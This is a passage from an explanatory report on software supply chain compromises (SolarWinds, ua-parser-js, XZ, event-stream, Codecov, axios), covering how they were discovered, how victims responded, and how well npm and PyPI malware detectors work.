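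If investigators had found the backdoor by the end of June, the March update would have gone undetected for about 98 days instead of 263. The attackers would have had more than five months less time inside their victims' networks.

SolarWinds says that throughout this period it was investigating and fixing vulnerabilities in Orion, but did not recognise any of them as what turned out to be SUNBURST. One possible reason for the failure is that people who see odd behaviour from a trusted product naturally look for a mistake that an outsider has exploited. Searching the source code for such a mistake would not have revealed SUNBURST, because the malicious code was only in the finished product, so somebody had to take apart the version that customers were running.

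### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye, a company that investigated break-ins, was itself a victim. Mandia told senators that the attackers had been in its network for several months but were active for only a few hours at a time, sometimes with a week between visits, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

FireEye discovered the attackers because of a newly registered phone. To connect from outside, its employees needed both a password and a code from a registered phone. In late November 2020, an automated alert showed that one employee's account had registered a second phone. According to *FireEye Breach Discovery*, r-dube's summary of press reports, the attackers already had that employee's password, and the alert went to both the employee and the security team.

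The alert would have been easy to ignore. Mandia (2021) told the House of Representatives in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. But the security team asked the employee, who had not registered a new device. FireEye now knew that an intruder was using the account, but not how the intruder had got in.

Just before Thanksgiving (26 November), Mandia went to the NSA. He suspected a Russian intelligence operation and was sure FireEye could not be the only victim, but nobody else was reporting anything. On 8 December, FireEye announced that an attacker, probably state-sponsored, had broken in and accessed the tools it used to test customers' security. It released more than 500 countermeasures so that other organisations could recognise those tools if anybody used them.

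At that point FireEye had still not connected the break-in to SolarWinds. About 100 investigators, nearly all of them highly experienced, ran out of leads. The earliest trace of the attackers was on a server running Orion, so the team decompiled the whole Orion platform, converting the finished program back into code that people can read, and found the backdoor.

FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, with technical signs that other organisations could search for. At least 16 days had passed since the alert about the phone. Few companies could have done the same. Mandia later said the experience must be deeply frustrating for victims who don't have hundreds of specialists to call on.

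Nakasone said that the NSA's "hunt team" had found the new malware, while Mandia testified that FireEye's own analysts had found the backdoor in Orion. Both accounts may be right, since several kinds of malware were involved and FireEye had already briefed the NSA.

The discovery depended heavily on luck. The attackers happened to choose a victim with unusual skills, they triggered an alert, and somebody followed it up. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's chairman, asked whether the country would still be unaware of the intrusion if FireEye had not detected it and chosen to report it. No law required the company to report it. Mandia told the House that the other victims did not know they had been compromised until the authorities or a business partner contacted them.

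### Stopping the backdoor and finding the intruders

On Sunday 13 December, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency order requiring federal agencies to disconnect and disable the compromised software, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. The order immediately cut the attackers' connection through Orion, but the agencies also lost a tool for monitoring their networks just as they were looking for intruders.

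Defenders could also turn the backdoor off remotely. Before contacting a control server, the backdoor looked up an address under a domain that the attackers controlled. If the answer fell within certain ranges, it shut down and changed a setting so that it would not run again. Mandia calls this a kill switch. FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, a domain registrar, to take control of the domain and send the shutdown answer to infected servers.

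The kill switch worked only on the backdoor in Orion. It could not remove intruders who had already moved to other machines or obtained working passwords. The attackers usually stopped relying on the backdoor once they had another way in, so the kill switch gave their main targets the least protection.

SolarWinds released fixes within three days of learning about the attack. Independent confirmation came on 30 December, 17 days after the public disclosure, when CISA told users that the NSA had examined the fixed version and verified that the malicious code was gone. Investigators found no sign of the backdoor in 16 other versions of Orion or in SolarWinds' other products.

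FireEye advised customers to consider preserving affected machines before installing an update. An update could close the backdoor and destroy evidence of what the attackers had done through it.

SolarWinds also had to replace its signing certificate, the electronic document that ties a signature to the company. The company had signed both clean and malicious versions of Orion with the same certificate, so rejecting everything signed with it would have blocked legitimate products too. Ramakrishna said the company was re-signing all of its products with new certificates, so that customers could stop trusting the old one without losing software they needed.

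The harder job was finding where the attackers had gone next. FireEye suggested several searches based on their habits:

- The attackers gave their own servers the names of machines in the victim's network. An organisation could search public scans of the internet for servers that used its internal names, then compare their addresses with its login records.
- A stolen account might log in from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them.
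- A single machine might log in to many others under several different accounts, which is uncommon in ordinary work.
- The attackers sometimes changed a scheduled task for long enough to run their own program and then changed it back. Records of such brief changes could expose them.

Each of these searches needed records from the months before December. An organisation that had not kept them could not rule out an intrusion, even if it found no trace of one. Rubio said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing that the attackers had used different servers and methods for each victim, so there was no standard cleanup procedure. Warner warned that the attackers' access, including at some of the largest technology suppliers, might allow further intrusions for years.

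### How SolarWinds changed its builds

SolarWinds reset the passwords for all users of its corporate and development systems and for the accounts it used to build Orion. It also required more than a password for remote access and limited what each employee could reach. These steps would make another break-in harder, but they would not reveal a tool already hidden on a build server.

To address that problem, the company began building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. If the results differed, developers would know that something was wrong before the release went out. An intruder would have to break into all three environments and make matching changes to repeat the 2020 attack undetected.

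This kind of comparison can catch code inserted during a build, but not malicious code already in the source, because all three environments would compile it and produce matching results. SolarWinds therefore kept separate checks on its source code, including automated analysis and attempts by its own testers to break in. Ramakrishna told senators that code signing by itself had "proven to be inadequate". In a later interview with Fortune (2021), he accepted that another breach was possible but expected the new practices to make one much less likely.

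### Sanctions and lawsuits

On 15 April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and imposed sanctions, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. Russia had denied any connection with the attacks.

In October 2022 SolarWinds settled a shareholders' class action for $26 million, SC Media reported. On 30 October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown, by then its chief information security officer, over what SolarWinds had disclosed to investors about its security. The SEC quoted internal presentations, including one from 2018 in which Brown described the company's critical assets as "very vulnerable". SolarWinds called the charges unfounded, and Brown's lawyer said his client had acted with diligence and integrity.

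In July 2024 the judge dismissed part of the case. By April 2025 one claim remained, and SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to decide it without a trial, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*. The SEC opposed the request in June. On 2 July the two sides told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, which the SEC's commissioners still had to approve, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

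The case ended without a penalty or an admission of wrongdoing. On 20 November 2025 the SEC and the defendants jointly asked the court to dismiss it "with prejudice", which prevents the SEC from suing again over the same conduct. The court approved the request, according to a case record at NYU (2025). Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side recovered its costs, and the defendants gave up any claims against the agency over the case.

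The SEC gave little explanation for dismissing the case. Its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the dismissal to the agency's discretion and says it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. The dismissal therefore leaves open whether SolarWinds misled its investors, and security executives at other companies cannot rely on it if the SEC brings a similar case against them.

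## ua-parser-js: a compromise that lasted four hours

ua-parser-js is a JavaScript library that identifies a website visitor's browser, operating system and device. On 22 October 2021 an attacker used the npm account of its developer, Faisal Salman, to publish three malicious versions. The backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion had gone undetected for about nine months. Salman noticed this attack and warned users within about three hours, and clean versions replaced the malicious ones an hour or so later.

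### 22 October 2021, hour by hour

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:15 | The attacker publishes versions 0.7.29, 0.8.0 and 1.0.0. |
| Probably before 15:06 | Salman investigates a flood of spam, finds the malicious versions and attaches a warning to them. |
| 15:06 | A message about a possible security problem appears in a chat channel for users of the programming language Kotlin. |
| 16:14 to 16:26 | Salman releases clean versions 0.7.30, 0.8.1 and 1.0.1. |
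| 20:38 | GitHub, which runs npm, publishes a security advisory. |

Parilli and Maclachlan investigated the attack for Mandiant, formerly FireEye. In *No Unaccompanied Miners* (2021), they take the starting time from the project's public discussion page.

Salman first noticed something was wrong when his inbox suddenly filled with spam from hundreds of websites, which prompted him to investigate. According to CNCF, he suspected that the attacker had sent the spam to hide emails from npm.

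He could not withdraw the malicious versions himself, apparently because of npm's rules on removing packages. Security Affairs quotes him as saying that he had written to npm's support team and could only "deprecate" the versions, which shows a warning to developers who install them. A developer on Kotlin Slack posted a build log containing the warning, "this package has been hijacked". This is probably the message that JetBrains' *Important* (2021) dates to 15:06. JetBrains develops Kotlin, and many Kotlin users were exposed because they ran Karma, a testing tool that depends on ua-parser-js.

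A deprecation warning does not stop an installation, so for at least another hour developers could see the warning in their logs while the malware was already running. Another Kotlin user saw the warning and realised less than an hour later that there was a cryptocurrency miner on the machine.

Sources disagree by a few minutes about when the compromise ended. Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021) puts the end between 16:16 and 16:26, and Truesec's *UAParser.js npm Package Supply Chain Attack* puts it at 16:27. The four hours cover only the period when the malicious versions were the newest. Truesec adds that people could still download them by version number for a while afterwards.

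The advisory came more than four hours after the clean versions, according to OSV's *Embedded malware in ua-parser-js* (2021). Anyone who relied on advisories alone would not have heard about the attack until more than eight hours after it began.

### Why the attacker published three versions

Before the attack, the project had no 0.8 or 1.0 releases. Many projects that used it specified a version range such as ^0.7.28. When the first number is 0, npm treats a change in the second number as breaking, so this range accepts only later 0.7 releases. Version 0.7.29 reached those projects. Version 0.8.0 could reach projects that accepted any release starting with 0, and version 1.0.0 could reach those that accepted any version. CNCF and Truesec both think the attacker wanted to match as many of these ranges as possible.

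Salman therefore needed three replacements. npm does not let anyone overwrite a published version, as npm's *numeric precision matters* explains, so each clean release needed a higher number than the malicious one it replaced. The 1.0 line continued after the incident, and many releases later the UAParser.js changelog still described 1.0.x as basically the same as 0.7.x, with a reference to the discussion of the hijack for the reason.

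### What the payload did

The payload ran from an install script and first checked the operating system. On Linux it looked up its location, stopped if the computer was in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan, and otherwise installed a program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero for the attacker. On Windows it skipped the location check and installed a miner and DanaBot, a program that steals passwords. On Macs it did nothing.

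DanaBot was the more serious of the two. Sonatype's *Popular npm Project Used by Millions Hijacked in Supply-Chain Attack* (2021) cites a BleepingComputer analysis that says it stole credentials from more than 100 Windows programs. It could also record keystrokes and give an attacker full control of the computer. DanaBot's developer rents it out to other criminals, and Zscaler found that the customer behind this attack had switched on only the part that steals credentials. Victims could not have known that at the time, and the customer could have changed the settings later.

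People noticed the miner first. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that one GitHub user suggested the same day that it might be camouflage. The site added the password stealer to its report on 23 October. A developer who deleted the miner on Friday evening and did nothing more could have lost every password saved in the browser.

### The look-alikes a week earlier

The same miner had already appeared on npm in three packages, klow, klown and okhsa, published between 12 and 15 October. The software security company Sonatype reported them to npm on 15 October, and npm removed them the same day. The klown package copied the branding and documentation of ua-parser-js. Sonatype noted the imitation in *Newly Found npm Malware Mines Cryptocurrency On Windows, Linux, MacOS Devices*, but could not tell how the packages' author meant to reach developers, since the names did not resemble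 likely typos.

A week after the report to npm, an attacker hijacked the real package. Sonatype found that the miners had the same file names and hashes as before, although the proceeds went to a different wallet. The install scripts were also very similar. Parilli and Maclachlan are highly confident that the same attacker was responsible for both and think klown, which had only 23 downloads, was a rehearsal.

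An even earlier sign may have appeared on 5 October, when somebody on a Russian hacking forum offered access to an npm developer's account for $20,000. The seller did not name the package but said it had more than seven million weekly installations and over 1,000 dependents. The seller also said the account had no two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The figures fit ua-parser-js, which had 1,215 direct dependents. Rapid7, which found the offer, says there is no definitive evidence linking the offer to the compromise.

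Somebody could have warned Salman on 15 October that an attacker was impersonating the project, which might have led him to change his password or turn on 2FA. But Sonatype says it had caught thousands of suspicious packages in the preceding weeks, and klown looked like a clumsy, failed imitation. Comparing new releases of popular packages with the scripts in recently removed malware would have been a more realistic safeguard. The two sets of scripts were similar enough that this might have caught the hijack within minutes.

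### How many computers installed it

The package had about seven million downloads a week. There are 168 hours in a week, so a rough estimate of the downloads during the attack is:

7,000,000 ÷ 168 ≈ 42,000 an hour

42,000 × 4 ≈ 170,000 in four hours

Salman's own guess was about 188,000 downloads, according to *Developer moves quickly to address vulnerabilities after his account was compromised*, which corresponds to nearly eight million a week. Both estimates assume that downloads are spread evenly over the week. The attack was on a Friday, in the afternoon in Europe and the morning in the eastern United States, when downloads were probably above average. If the rate was twice the average, there were about 330,000 downloads.

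These figures are rough upper limits, because lock files and exact version numbers would have kept many projects on older, clean versions, and npm's counts also include automated copying.

A malicious download did not always lead to an infection, because the payload could not start if the developer had disabled install scripts, and security software sometimes blocked it. In *Windows Defender reports multiple malicious files and commands when running expo init*, yves-bonami described getting a security alert while following a beginner's guide to Expo, a toolkit for building apps. The guide did not tell readers to install ua-parser-js, which came as a dependency of other packages.

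One counted download could, however, have infected several computers. Many companies cache packages locally so that their developers do not have to download them again, and npm does not count installations from those caches.

If 5% of the 170,000 downloads were of a malicious version and the payload ran in half of those cases, there would have been about 4,250 infections. If only 1% were malicious and the payload still ran in half of cases, there would have been 850. Nobody has published the real shares.

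The few observations from security companies cover only their own customers. Kaspersky's *Popular JavaScript package UAParser.js infected with malware* reports that the company detected the malware at several dozen corporate clients within three days. CrowdStrike's *Compromised NPM Package Used in Supply Chain Attack* says the number of affected users is unknown. Mandiant responded to infections at several organisations and saw no further malicious activity at any of them, but its customers had professional help that most npm users lack.

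### Cleaning an affected computer

Late on the evening of the attack, CISA published an alert, *Malware Discovered in Popular NPM Package, ua-parser-js* (2021). It warned that an attacker might take control of affected systems, but the only step it spelled out was to update to the clean versions. Updating removed the malicious package but left behind the programs it had installed.

GitHub's advisory, to which CISA linked, went much further. It told users to treat any computer that had the package "installed or running" as "fully compromised", and to use a different computer to replace all the secrets stored there. A new password typed on the infected computer might also have gone to the attacker. The advisory also warned that removing the package might not remove everything the attacker had installed. Once installed, the miner and DanaBot were separate programs from the package, and DanaBot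 could have let the attacker add others.

*NPM library UA-Parser-JS hijacked* (2021), by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions, recommended searching for known malicious files, deleting any found and changing passwords. Such a search finds only files that investigators already know about. Truesec recommended reinstalling affected machines entirely, which takes more work but is safer given what DanaBot could do.

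Working out which computers were affected was difficult too. Truesec warned that a clean lock file in a project's main code did not rule out a compromise, because a developer or an automated build might have tried an update that was never merged. It suggested searching package caches on developers' machines, build servers and company-wide package stores.

DanaBot copied browser cookies as well as passwords, so both were worth replacing. A cookie can keep a user logged in to a website without a password. One Kotlin user was confident that a password manager had kept their passwords safe, but still logged out of every account so that any stolen cookies would stop working.

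### coa and rc

On 4 November, thirteen days later, the attacker hijacked two more packages, coa, which helps programs read typed commands and had about 8.8 million weekly downloads, and rc, which loads settings and had about 14.2 million. Mandiant attributes all three hijacks to the same attacker. Zscaler traced the malware in the ua-parser-js and coa attacks to the same DanaBot customer. Early reports, including The Record's *Malware found in coa and rc* (2021), called the malware Qakbot, a different password stealer, because Windows Defender and other security programs labelled it that way.

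The malicious coa releases crashed builds of applications made with React, a popular toolkit for web pages. Someone opened a public discussion of the problem ten minutes after the release, according to CNCF's *Compromise of NPM packages coa and rc*. CNCF thinks a quieter attack could have done far more damage.

The Record argued that neither hijack could have gone unnoticed, since both packages were very widely used and the malicious code was poorly hidden. Any new release would also have looked odd, because coa's previous release was in December 2018 and rc's was in December 2015. But the rc hijack took hours longer to discover, even though rc was more popular and had been dormant for longer. The main difference seems to be that the compromised coa release broke people's builds.

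### npm's new rules for accounts

Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got into Salman's account. On 15 November, GitHub (2021) named the three hijacks as examples of account takeovers and said that such attacks had "at times" involved accounts without 2FA. It announced that it would require maintainers of popular packages to use 2FA.

The first, smaller change began on 7 December, according to GitHub's *Enrolling all npm publishers in enhanced login verification* (2021). When publishers without 2FA logged in, npm emailed them a one-time code and asked them to enter it. This would stop an attacker who had only a reused password, but not one who could also read the developer's email. GitHub told developers that the code was not a substitute for 2FA.

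GitHub made 2FA mandatory for npm package maintainers in stages. *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced the requirement on 1 February for the 100 packages with the most dependents. *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) extended it to the top 500 on 31 May. The last stage began on 1 November, when *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) extended it to every package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents. By then, a little over a year after the first hijack, the rule applied to all three packages.

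Voluntary adoption would probably have taken much longer. In spring 2022 only 6.44% of npm users had any form of 2FA, The Record reported.

The rules protected logins, but attackers had other ways to publish. On 2 November 2021, two days before the coa and rc hijacks, researchers reported a flaw in npm that let an attacker publish new versions of any package without permission. GitHub fixed it within six hours. Its records showed no sign of malicious use, but they went back only to September 2020 and the flaw was older. Attackers could also steal publishing tokens, which automated build systems use because no person is there to enter a code.

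Attackers can also trick a developer into handing over the second proof of identity that two-factor authentication (2FA) requires. The September 2025 hijacks of very popular npm packages began with a convincing email to the maintainer Josh Junon about resetting his 2FA, according to fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) describes the tighter rules GitHub announced later that month. Developers publishing from their own machines would need 2FA, and certain tokens would expire after seven days. GitHub also promoted "trusted publishing", which lets a build system publish a package without storing a long-lived token that an attacker could steal.

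## How compromises come to light

Faisal Salman discovered the ua-parser-js hijack after a flood of spam, and FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor after following up an alert about a newly registered phone. In both cases the first clue came from outside the altered software. Other compromises are discovered through the software itself, when a user notices a side effect, a file does not match its published hash, or an automated scanner flags a new release.

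| Case | Malicious release | First recognised | Delay | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 24 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 33 days | Slow logins |
| event-stream | 5 October 2018 | 20 November 2018 | 46 days | An unexpected warning |
| Codecov | 31 January 2021 | 1 April 2021 | 60 days | A hash that did not match |
| plain-crypto-js, the malicious dependency in the axios hijack | 30 March 2026, 23:59 UTC | 31 March 2026, about 00:05 UTC | About 6 minutes | An automated scan |

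### Side effects that users noticed

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was running performance tests and wanted the computer to do as little else as possible. Freund noticed that the program that handles remote logins was using a surprising amount of processor time, even when logins failed immediately because of a wrong username. Freund traced the activity to liblzma, a component of XZ Utils, and then remembered an odd error in an automated test a few weeks earlier. In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund wrote that finding the backdoor had "required a lot of coincidences".

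The backdoor slowed a failed login from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8 seconds, according to the warning Freund published on 29 March. The delay appeared to come from the backdoor searching the login program's memory for the function it was meant to replace. Freund could not at first reproduce the slowdown by starting the program by hand, apparently because the backdoor stayed inactive outside its normal setting.

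Other people had already seen memory errors in liblzma, which began appearing in Red Hat's Linux distributions on 4 March, nine days after the malicious release, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March and the real one a day later, in a new version with an altered backdoor. Because the explanation came from the project's own maintainer, people had little reason to investigate further.

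Debian adopted the new version on 27 March. On 28 March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same, and Freund privately alerted Debian. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) calls the discovery pretty much accidental and says it came weeks before the backdoor would have become part of Debian and Red Hat Linux.

In 2018 a warning message exposed the compromise of event-stream, an npm package that 3,931 other packages used. Its maintainer had handed it to a volunteer, right9ctrl, who added a dependency, flatmap-stream, on 9 September. The dependency was harmless until a new version added a malicious payload on 5 October, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). By then right9ctrl had removed flatmap-stream from the newest version of event-stream, 4.0.0. A developer reading the current code would have seen nothing wrong, but projects that accepted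 only 3.x releases could still install the payload.

The payload was encrypted, and the key was the description of one project, a bitcoin wallet called Copay. The payload was designed to steal from accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that on other developers' machines the decryption failed and the payload did nothing. But the package still tried to decrypt it on those machines, using a function that the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, were phasing out.

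On 29 October a developer using the latest Node.js reported an unexpected warning from nodemon, a tool that relied on event-stream. The error trace, discussed in *Deprecation warning at start*, named a file in flatmap-stream, and a user called Ayrton Sparling followed it to strange code that looked like a disguised payload. Sparling reported it on 20 November, 46 days after the code was released. Snyk's first report gave the delay as two and a half months, which includes nearly four weeks when the dependency was still clean.

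By its own account, npm learned of the attack on 26 November and removed the packages, after about eight million downloads. Snyk concluded in its post-mortem that the payload would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning. The attacker could have avoided the warning by using a newer function.

### A file that did not match

Codecov's service measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers' build systems downloaded and ran a script, the Bash Uploader, to send Codecov their results. On 31 January 2021, an attacker altered the script so that it also copied the build systems' settings, which often include secrets.

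On 1 April a customer calculated the hash of Codecov's script and saw that it differed from the one on GitHub. The customer emailed Codecov, which removed the malicious code, according to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021). The tampered script had been online for 60 days. Customers received no warning until 15 April, two weeks after the discovery, according to CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021).

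The check worked because the script was in Codecov's cloud storage and the hash was on GitHub. The attacker had a key that allowed changes to the script, but the hash stayed the same. If Codecov had kept both in the same storage, the attacker could have replaced them together.

Any customer could have found the mismatch on the first day, so the delay depended on when somebody checked and reported it. Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented how to check. On 29 April, two weeks after the public warning, Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI* that even the Python language's own build systems still ran the script without validating it.

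A mismatch is a useful warning sign only if the files normally match. The XZ release archive also differed from the project's public source code, because it contained a malicious build file that was missing from the repository. But developers routinely added files when preparing a release, so an extra file was not suspicious in itself.

### An alarm before the hijack

The malicious version of plain-crypto-js appeared on npm at 23:59:12 UTC on 30 March 2026, according to Socket (2026), a company that scans new packages. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* reports that Socket's automated system flagged the package within six minutes. Trend Micro also reports that scanners flagged it within minutes.

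The attacker published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21, about a quarter of an hour after Socket's system flagged plain-crypto-js, and another at 01:00, according to StepSecurity. Both versions installed plain-crypto-js as a dependency. If npm had removed that package as soon as it was flagged, the axios releases would have had no payload to deliver.

The malicious packages stayed online for about three hours. StepSecurity puts their removal at around 03:15, Tafani-Dereeper (2026) at 03:25 and OpenSourceMalware at 03:40. At about 02:30 the attacker used the hijacked account to delete a public warning, and StepSecurity's Ashish Kurmi posted another at 03:00. According to OpenSourceMalware's timeline, a developer did not contact npm until 03:20. Another developer on the project could not lock the attacker out because the hijacked account had greater permissions.

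Luck played little part in the alarm, because the scanner checked new packages automatically. The attacker had published a clean version first, but this did not prevent the alarm.

### How scanners examine a package

The simplest scanners search a package's files for suspicious patterns without running them. Some scanners for model files do the same. More careful rules, such as those in the open-source scanner GuardDog, trace how data moves through the code. Many legitimate programs read passwords, and many send data over the internet, but a program that sends passwords to an unfamiliar address deserves attention. Other scanners count features such as encoded text and calls to sensitive functions, then use machine learning to compare the counts with those of known malicious and harmless packages.

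A scanner can also compare a release with the previous version. A small update that adds an install script or an unfamiliar dependency is suspicious, as in the axios hijack. The method is less useful against look-alikes, which may have no previous version. It might also have missed the event-stream attack, because flatmap-stream was harmless when right9ctrl added it.

Other scanners install the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and record what it does. *DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) installed Python packages on a group of small computers and recorded file access, network connections and requests to the operating system for 120 seconds. It classified 96% of packages correctly and also flagged 11 that PyPI had treated as harmless. The team confirmed six as malicious, and PyPI removed four. But this method misses a payload that stays inactive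 during the test. SUNBURST waited 12 to 14 days, and the event-stream payload ran only in Copay's build.

Language models can read a package's code and assess whether its behaviour fits the package's stated purpose. They can detect suspicious behaviour that no rule describes, but reading every file takes time, and the results depend heavily on what other input the model is given.

### How well detectors work

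In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious npm releases and 7,288 popular packages they believed to be harmless. Recall is the share of malicious releases that a detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Method | Recall | Precision |
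|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Static rules | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| GuardDog | Static rules that follow data | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| Packj (trace mode) | Sandbox | 95.5% | 56.8% |
| SAP (XGBoost version) | Machine learning | 83.5% | 94.5% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 44.4% | 98.2% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known attacks | 93.8% | 98.2% |

Malicious packages are hard to detect mainly because they use many of the same functions as harmless ones. For example, the command that starts a build tool can also start a backdoor. OSSGadget and Packj flag such functions fairly freely, so they catch most malware but also raise thousands of false alarms. OSSGadget even flags the names of download tools in a package's documentation.

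SocketAI and IntelGuard ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. IntelGuard gave the model similar examples from a collection of more than 8,000 reports on past attacks. SocketAI had the model challenge its own findings of malware, which often led it to drop correct ones. SocketAI also skipped files in packages with more than 20 files. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so Socket's commercial service may do better. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and newer models might do better with either method.

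The scanners also differ in speed. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package and SocketAI took 146 seconds. At that rate, one copy of SocketAI would need about four days to examine one day's releases on PyPI. Guo and colleagues suggest running a fast scanner on every package and using a language model only on the packages the scanner flags.

Detectors can also become outdated. One version of SAP caught 87% of the malicious releases from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The attackers' code had become simpler and looked more like ordinary software, but they had not become better at hiding it. Across the whole collection, 80% of the malicious releases used no evasion technique. The code may be changing again. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Amazon warned in August 2026 that generative AI was already altering what malicious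 packages look like.

In 21% of the malicious releases, the attack was entirely in the install script, so detectors that read only the program's code could not detect it. Now that npm no longer runs install scripts without approval, attackers have a reason to put payloads elsewhere. Results from older malware may therefore not reflect how well the same detectors work now.

### False alarms and the base rate

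Nearly half of the releases in the npm comparison were malicious. On a real registry, almost all releases are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages, or 1.5%. At that rate, a registry with 2,500 new releases a day would get about 37 false alarms a day. The real number might be lower, because popular packages tend to trigger more false alarms than others.

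Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tested a machine learning detector on the 91,949 releases they collected from PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. This is about 2,500 releases a day. They set the detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

2,500 × 0.001 = 2.5 false alarms a day

About six of the 2,500 daily releases were malicious, and the detector caught 43% of them:

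6 × 0.43 ≈ 2.6 true alarms a day

The actual figures were 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 true ones. The detector flagged only one harmless release in a thousand, but malicious releases were so rare that almost half of its alarms were false.

Montaruli and colleagues could adjust the detector's sensitivity. The table shows what happened to the 216 known malicious releases at four settings.

| Maximum false alarm rate | Malicious releases caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that were correct |
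|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 2.2 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 21 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 247 | 2% |

The 1% setting caught almost twice as much malware as the 0.1% setting, but PyPI has few people to check the alarms. Its maintainers told earlier researchers they could spend about 20 minutes a week checking alarms, at roughly a minute each. PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms.

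Montaruli and colleagues argue that the 0.1% setting fits this budget, because checking the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But the maintainers would also have to check the true alarms, since they could not tell them from the false ones in advance, and checking both would take about 33 minutes a week. At the 1% setting, the work would take about three hours a week.

A company can use a more sensitive setting because it needs to check only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues also tested the detector on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company relied on. The 10% setting produced 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 1.24 a day. None of the releases was malicious, so the test could not measure how many attacks the detector would have caught.

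The detection rates in the PyPI test are probably too high, because the 216 malicious releases include only ones somebody had found. Laboratory results can overstate detection even more. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an earlier version of the detector caught 95% of the malware in a research collection but only about 69% of the known malware in a live test on PyPI in late 2024. When the researchers disguised the malicious code in the research collection, the detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Training on disguised examples raised it to 87%, though the test used the same kinds of disguise as the training.

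### What shortens or lengthens the delay

Compromises tend to be discovered sooner when they have side effects that users can notice, as when the malicious release of coa broke people's builds. A payload that runs immediately also gives users and sandboxes an early chance to notice it, and a popular package has more users who might spot it.

Narrow targeting and dormancy usually make a compromise harder to notice. The event-stream payload stayed inactive for almost everyone who downloaded it, so its victims were nearly the only people who could have noticed the theft. The XZ backdoor would activate only when somebody with the right key tried to log in, and nobody has seen an attacker use it.

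However, attempts to hide a payload can also make it easier to detect. The encryption that kept the event-stream payload inactive outside Copay also caused the warning that exposed it. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, more detectors caught packages with four or more evasion techniques than packages with two or three, because heavily disguised code looks abnormal.

The Codecov compromise is an exception to this pattern because it lasted 60 days under conditions that should have led to quick discovery. The malicious script ran immediately and stole from any customer that used it. The company had more than 29,000 customers, and investigators said the attackers had breached hundreds of their networks, according to *Codecov Ditches Bash Uploader for a NodeJS Executable*.

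The Codecov compromise probably took so long to detect because so few people were watching. The script ran on automated build systems and apparently kept working normally, so customers saw nothing unusual. Codecov also distributed it from its own storage rather than through a registry, so companies that scan new packages on npm or PyPI would not have examined the change. Having many users shortens the delay only if some of them, or a scanner, can detect that something is wrong.

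XZ, by contrast, was discovered sooner than the pattern would suggest. The backdoor was dormant and had reached few users outside pre-release versions of Linux, yet its delay was shorter than Codecov's. Freund was running performance tests, which made a slowdown of half a second noticeable. These properties can indicate which compromises are likely to last, but detection depends too much on chance for them to predict the delay in a single case.

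Codecov now relies less on luck to detect tampering, because any change to the uploader in its cloud storage triggers an alert. Such an alert could have exposed the attack on the first day.

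## Does waiting before installing new releases help?

A cooldown is a rule against installing any release younger than a set age. It gives scanners, maintainers and other users time to find a malicious release before the waiting user installs it, but it does not detect anything itself.

The developer William Woodruff made the best-known case for cooldowns in a blog post on 21 November 2025, which Willison (2025) recommended the same day. Woodruff called them "free, easy, and incredibly effective" against most supply chain attacks on open-source software. In a reply written a day later, insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, accepted only that they are easy. The argument has three premises:

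1. Defenders find most malicious releases within a few days.
2. They find them without any help from the people who are waiting.
3. Few updates are so urgent that a delay of a few days does harm.

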